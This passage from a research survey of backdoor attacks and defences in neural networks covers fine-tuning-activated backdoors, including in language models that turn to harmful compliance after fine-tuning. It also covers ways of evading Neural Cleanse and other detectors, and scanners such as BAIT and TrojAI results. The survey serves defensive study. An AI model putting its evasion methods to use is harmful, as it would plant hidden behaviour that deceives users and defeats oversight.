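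The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, strongly affected both backdoor removal and accuracy. A constant rate of 0.5 removed the backdoors quickly but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60% after 15 updates. Raising the rate gradually to 0.5 and then lowering it to zero removed most backdoors in a single update and kept accuracy at 91%. This defence adds little work for owners who already update their models. However, the experiments used only two simple image datasets and did not test latent backdoors.

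Partly faded backdoors are harder for Neural Cleanse to detect because it searches for a pattern that works on nearly every image. When the researchers lowered this requirement to 50% of images, the average anomaly index of clean models rose to 2.27, above the threshold for calling a model infected.

### Fine-tuning as the activating step

Other researchers designed attacks in which fine-tuning strengthens the hidden behaviour instead of erasing it. Hibernated Backdoor (2022) prepares an image model so that training on clean data also reinforces the response to a trigger. *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The attack simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that an unwanted behaviour appears only after fine-tuning.

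In the revised version, *Watch Your Steps* (2026), an attacked Phi-2 model mentioned a chosen brand in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. An attacked Llama-3.2-3B model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before the same kind of fine-tuning and 94.7% afterwards, while the ordinary version of Llama complied with 4.4% before and 24.2% afterwards. The attack did not always work. After fine-tuning on a set of general instructions, the attacked Phi-2 mentioned the brand in only 0.6% of its answers.

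These behaviours generally need no trigger in the input, so most of them are not backdoors in the sense used here, and the revised title drops the word. Gloaguen and colleagues say they are the first to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can activate hidden behaviour. That is plausible for language models, but latent backdoor attacks on image classifiers already relied on a customer's ordinary training to complete them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

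*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returned to image models and triggers. Its attack also simulates fine-tuning, but uses a public dataset in place of the user's own data. This relies on common concepts, such as "dog", having similar features in different datasets. The attack's success rate on five image datasets was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. The users in these tests fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

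### The 2019 attack under full fine-tuning

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested whether latent backdoors survive when users retrain every layer. The 2019 attack mostly failed, with a success rate of 2.26% on a set of aerial photographs with 45 labels. This agrees with what Yao and colleagues had found when they unfroze earlier layers.

The 2019 attack's 57.02% success rate on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because there are only two labels, tumour and no tumour, and the target was "no tumour". Suppose a classifier ignores the trigger and is 90% accurate on both kinds of image. Given 100 images, half of them with tumours, it will label 45 healthy images and 5 tumour images "no tumour", which the usual measure counts as 50% attack success.

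Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, the flip rate. This is the share of images from outside the target label that the model assigns to the target label with the trigger but not without it. In the invented example, the flip rate is zero. On Camelyon17, the 2019 attack's flip rate was 1.89%, so the trigger changed the model's answer for fewer than two in 100 tumour images.

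Jin and colleagues' own attack trains the backdoor together with the task the attacker expects users to have, then suppresses the backdoor before release. Its success rate was as high as 97% by the usual measure. On Camelyon17, its flip rate was 71.81%, compared with 63.26% for Hibernated Backdoor, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. The advantage was much clearer when the attacker and the user had different sets of aerial photographs, with flip rates of 87.46% for the new attack and 17.93% for the next best.

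The attack no longer needs frozen layers, but the attacker still has to guess the user's task and obtain similar images. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the flip rate was only 0.04%.

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, mostly on classifiers of aerial photographs:

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger inversion for each label | Flagged one of five fine-tuned models, but suspected the wrong labels |
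| DECREE | Trigger inversion without labels | Flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes inactive neurons | Cut attack success from 87% to 20% and accuracy from 93% to 62%; further fine-tuning restored attack success to 48% |
| MIMIC | Trains a cleaned model with the help of a reference model | Cut attack success below 4%, but it rose to as much as 47% after fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and retrains the model on correct labels | Left 81.5% attack success after fine-tuning |
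| DeDe | Rejects suspicious images | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector | Trigger inversion for CLIP models | Flagged all five infected models and cut attack success to 2.15%, with 95.07% accuracy |

In 2019, retraining earlier layers was the only defence that reliably removed a latent backdoor. With the new attack, further training on clean data can bring back a backdoor that a defence seemed to remove. A low attack success rate right after a repair therefore does not show that a model is safe to adapt. CLIP-Inspector is the exception among the seven, but it works only on CLIP models.

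## How Neural Cleanse was evaded and revised, 2019 to 2026

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is small, works on nearly every image, and works whatever the image shows. Wang and colleagues measured where each assumption fails. Later attacks exploited those failures, and later detectors tried to work without the assumptions.

### Large and faint triggers

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) studied an attacker who edits a trained network's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. On handwritten digits, triggers larger than 12×12 pixels cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate to 10% or less, while the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. A 12×12 square covers 18% of a digit image, which is the detection limit Wang and colleagues had found on the same dataset. The result confirms a known weakness and probably had little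 to do with how the backdoor was planted.

People would notice a large square trigger, and Wang and colleagues had left open whether an attacker could hide a large trigger. *Checkerboard* shows that one can. Its faint pattern changes each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 10/255 of the brightness range. The attack succeeded 95.72% of the time after altering only 20 of the 50,000 training images and leaving their labels correct. Neural Cleanse classified the infected models as clean, with anomaly indices of about 1.

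Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by adding up its mask values, so a faint pattern counts as large if it covers every pixel. In a uniformly mid-grey image of 32×32 pixels, moving each pixel by 10/255 towards black or white requires a mask value of about 0.08 per pixel. These values add up to about 80, compared with 16 for an opaque 4×4 square. The penalty on large masks therefore pushes the search away from a trigger of this kind.

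Blurring the images is a better defence against this trigger. Strong blurring cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to below 1%, although a version of the attack adapted to blurring still succeeded 51% to 71% of the time.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on at least 99% of clean images, so an attacker can evade it by accepting a less reliable backdoor. When Hong and colleagues used an 8×8 trigger and lowered attack success slightly, to 93%, Neural Cleanse detected none of their models. With a 4×4 trigger, evading detection reduced attack success by 46%.

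In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) weakened backdoors much further, until only a small share of triggered images received the target label. Neural Cleanse flagged the original models but not the weakened ones. The paper shows this in charts of trigger sizes, without anomaly indices, but gives scores for two other detectors. FreeEagle, which checks whether one label dominates the network's internal features, scored a model at 2.511 before weakening and 0.219 after, against a threshold of 1. DeBackdoor searches for a trigger without using the model's weights. On CIFAR-10, its best pattern scored 0.91 on the original model and 0.16 on the weakened one, close to the 0.11 for a clean model.

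A backdoor that seldom works is also less useful to the attacker. Riaz and Yu assume that the attacker keeps a copy of the model and adjusts each triggered image until it succeeds. This took about two optimisation steps on average, against about 30 for ordinary images on a clean model. But an attacker with a copy of the model can make adversarial examples without any backdoor, so saving about 28 steps is a modest gain. The backdoor's durability is a better reason to want it, because reducing the images' colour depth and blurring them undid 80% of the adversarial examples but only 0.05% of the backdoor attacks.

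A defender cannot simply relax the 99% requirement, because clean models then start to look infected, as Li and colleagues found.

Source-specific backdoors break the third assumption. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that these backdoors evade Neural Cleanse and several other defences of the time, although the much slower search over pairs of labels should still find them.

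### Physical objects as triggers

In its 2019 papers, Zhao's group added triggers to images digitally. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021), also from the group, tested real objects as triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven kinds of object, including sunglasses and earrings, and used the photographs to attack face recognition models.

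The attacks could be highly successful, depending on the object's position. Earrings worked poorly because face recognition models rely mostly on features within the face. Neural Cleanse and three other defences were ineffective against the successful attacks. Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed pattern at fixed pixels, but the position, angle and apparent size of a pair of sunglasses change from one photograph to the next.

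### Patterns that nobody planted

Neural Cleanse can also find a trigger for a clean label, because untampered networks have universal perturbations too. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10, in which Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern that looks like an aeroplane for the label "airplane". The pattern made the network predict that label almost every time, although nobody had planted a backdoor for it.

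Their remedy is to compare the suspect model with a copy retrained on a small set of trusted images, in a way meant to disrupt any backdoor. They search for a pattern that produces the target label in the original but not in the copy. A natural weakness should be present in both models, while a planted backdoor should be much stronger in the original.

Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen infected model receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike accuracy, ROC-AUC does not depend on the detection threshold, so even with a high-scoring detector, the defender still has to work out where to set it. Against an ordinary patch trigger, the new method scored 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on the much larger ImageNet. It outperformed Neural Cleanse on such triggers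 at every amount of poisoning they tried.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA. It calls the unplanted weaknesses "natural" trojans. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show them together. Someone who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger.

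An alarm about a natural trojan is therefore false if the user wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged the model, but it may be correct if the user wants to know whether an attacker could fool the model with a small pattern. Neural Cleanse is closer to answering the second question, because it measures how easily a pattern can force each label and cannot establish anyone's intent.

### What unlearning one trigger removes

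Lukas and Kerschbaum tested Neural Cleanse's unlearning repair against six attacks, using trusted images equal to 5% of the training set and allowing accuracy to fall by at most two points. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: attack success before and after repair | ImageNet: attack success before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100%, 10% | 97%, 62% |
| Patch, adapted to evade defences | 100%, 11% | 75%, 15% |
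| Blended pattern, adapted to evade defences | 94%, 79% | 56%, 46% |
| Adversarial pattern | 98%, 95% | 46%, 22% |
| Reflection | 38%, 33% | 74%, 8% |
| Image warping | 29%, 28% | 20%, 7% |

On CIFAR-10, the repair worked against patches but did little against other triggers. On ImageNet, the ordinary patch still worked on 62% of images after the repair, even though backdoors in these larger models were easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum attribute the failures to reverse-engineered triggers that differ too much from the attacker's own. A small pattern that works is enough to detect a backdoor, even if it doesn't resemble the real trigger closely enough for unlearning to succeed.

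Even unlearning an exact copy of the trigger may not remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) unlearned the attacker's actual trigger and then searched for other image alterations that produced the target label. For most attacks, the original trigger's success rate fell to about chance, but other alterations often remained highly effective. The paper shows these results only in charts, but it gives figures for two other repair methods, BAN and NAD. On CIFAR-10, these methods reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21%, where chance is about 10%, while other alterations still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images.

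Abad and colleagues use "latent backdoor" to mean a region of the network's internal features that still leads to the target label after the original trigger has stopped working. Yao and colleagues use the same term for something unrelated, backdoors in teacher models.

These results are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they appear. The search computes a new alteration for every image, as an adversarial attack does, and adversarial attacks can force a chosen label on networks that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues try to rule this out by guiding the search towards the features that the original trigger produces. But on a patch-backdoored CIFAR-10 model before any repair, an ordinary adversarial attack without this guidance succeeded on 99.89% of images, compared with 99.78% for the guided search. They do not report how often the guided search succeeds on clean models. They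 acknowledge that a single alteration working on many images would be the strongest evidence, and leave that to future work.

Wang and colleagues' Trojan Square model is better evidence for the same conclusion. Pruning disabled the reverse-engineered trigger, but the attacker's trigger still worked. Because the attacker's trigger was one fixed pattern, adversarial alterations of individual images cannot explain the result.

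How well a defense works also depends on the attacker's access. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no attack by data poisoning alone that was both hard to detect and hard to repair. More poisoned images made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to find. An attacker who controlled the training process could make a backdoor that resisted both detection and repair. One such backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and their detector's ROC-AUC was at most 0.66.

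Hong and colleagues believe that no tool will ever find every backdoor in an arbitrary network, just as no tool can find every malicious function in a compiled program. They would prefer that suppliers prove cryptographically that they trained a model as agreed, but in 2021 they considered this too inefficient to be practical.

### Searching beyond image patches

Several later detectors kept Neural Cleanse's central idea of searching for whatever activates a backdoor, but changed what they search for. FeatureRE (2022) handles triggers such as a change in an image's style, which no fixed patch can reproduce. It constrains how a candidate trigger changes the network's internal features, as well as how many pixels it covers, and its paper reports an average detection accuracy of 93%. UNICORN (2023) generalises the approach by also learning a transformation of the image and searching for the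 trigger in the transformed version.

Searching in feature space does not completely solve the problem of faint triggers. *Checkerboard* also evaded BTI-DBF, a 2024 method that tries to separate trigger features from an image's normal content. The patterns BTI-DBF reconstructed did not lead the model to any particular label.

*CLIP-Inspector* instead lets the search alter every pixel but caps each change at 4/255, so it no longer penalizes a faint pattern for covering the whole image. It then scores each label by how often its pattern works and how easily the search found it. The test covered CLIP models that a service provider had adapted to a customer's task, with four kinds of backdoor. CLIP-Inspector had a ROC-AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse, which was no better than guessing. CLIP-Inspector needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can be unrelated to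 the model's task.

Searching for a trigger in text requires a different method because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. PICCOLO (2022) therefore assigns every word in the vocabulary a probability of belonging to the trigger and adjusts those probabilities. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words. The evaluation covered more than 3,800 text models, and PICCOLO's accuracy was above 0.9 on most of the attacks.

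Object detectors pose another problem because they locate and label several objects in one picture, and a trigger may affect only one of them. A scanner must work out both what the trigger looks like and which objects it affects. ODSCAN (2024), a scanner designed for object detectors, had an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for older scanners adapted to the task.

BAIT (2025) scans large language models for a backdoor's target output instead of its trigger, because there are far too many possible trigger phrases to try. If a backdoor makes a model produce one particular text, each word of that text becomes an unusually strong cue for the next, so supplying the first word can be enough to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries different first words after ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that the model produces with suspicious consistency. Its ROC-AUC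 was 0.98 on 125 models.

### The TrojAI competition

Much of this work took place within TrojAI. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, three months before the Neural Cleanse presentation, so the paper did not prompt it. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate test teams ran them on models the researchers had not seen. The programme started with detection in 2020 and added backdoor removal in 2022.

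Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model on any input. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has comparable reference models, but is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Their group includes teams that built such scanners, but the separate testing makes the judgement more credible.

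The success is due more to trigger inversion as a family of methods than to the original Neural Cleanse. On object detectors, Neural Cleanse and a similar scanner took about 50 hours per model on average, 300 times the 10-minute limit. Reese and colleagues also found that methods rarely transferred from one kind of model to another without substantial extra work.

BAIT achieved a perfect score in one TrojAI round on language models, yet the report describes these models as an unsolved security problem. A perfect score on one collection of models does not show that a detector can handle other kinds of backdoor. BAIT depends on a backdoor that produces a recognisable text, but a backdoor might instead make a model write subtly insecure code or comply with harmful requests, in different words each time, leaving no fixed text to find. Reese and colleagues are also concerned about triggers that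 consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem for other kinds of model too. According to Reese and colleagues, the methods tested in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining model scans with checks on where data and models come from, input filtering, and monitoring after deployment.

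### Trapdoors and tracing poisoned data

Zhao's group also used backdoors defensively. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues planted backdoors, which they called trapdoors, in their own models. An attacker who searches for an adversarial example is likely to find a trapdoor, much as the search in Neural Cleanse finds a backdoor. The owner knows which neurons the trapdoor activates and can reject inputs that activate them in the same way. The input filter in Neural Cleanse also relied on neuron activations.

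*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for use after an attack has succeeded. Given one input that the model misclassified, the method groups the training examples by their effect on the model and repeatedly discards groups that did not contribute to the error. Across six kinds of poisoning attack, more than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found about 97% of all the poisoned examples. It needs the original training data, so a customer who only downloaded the model cannot use it.
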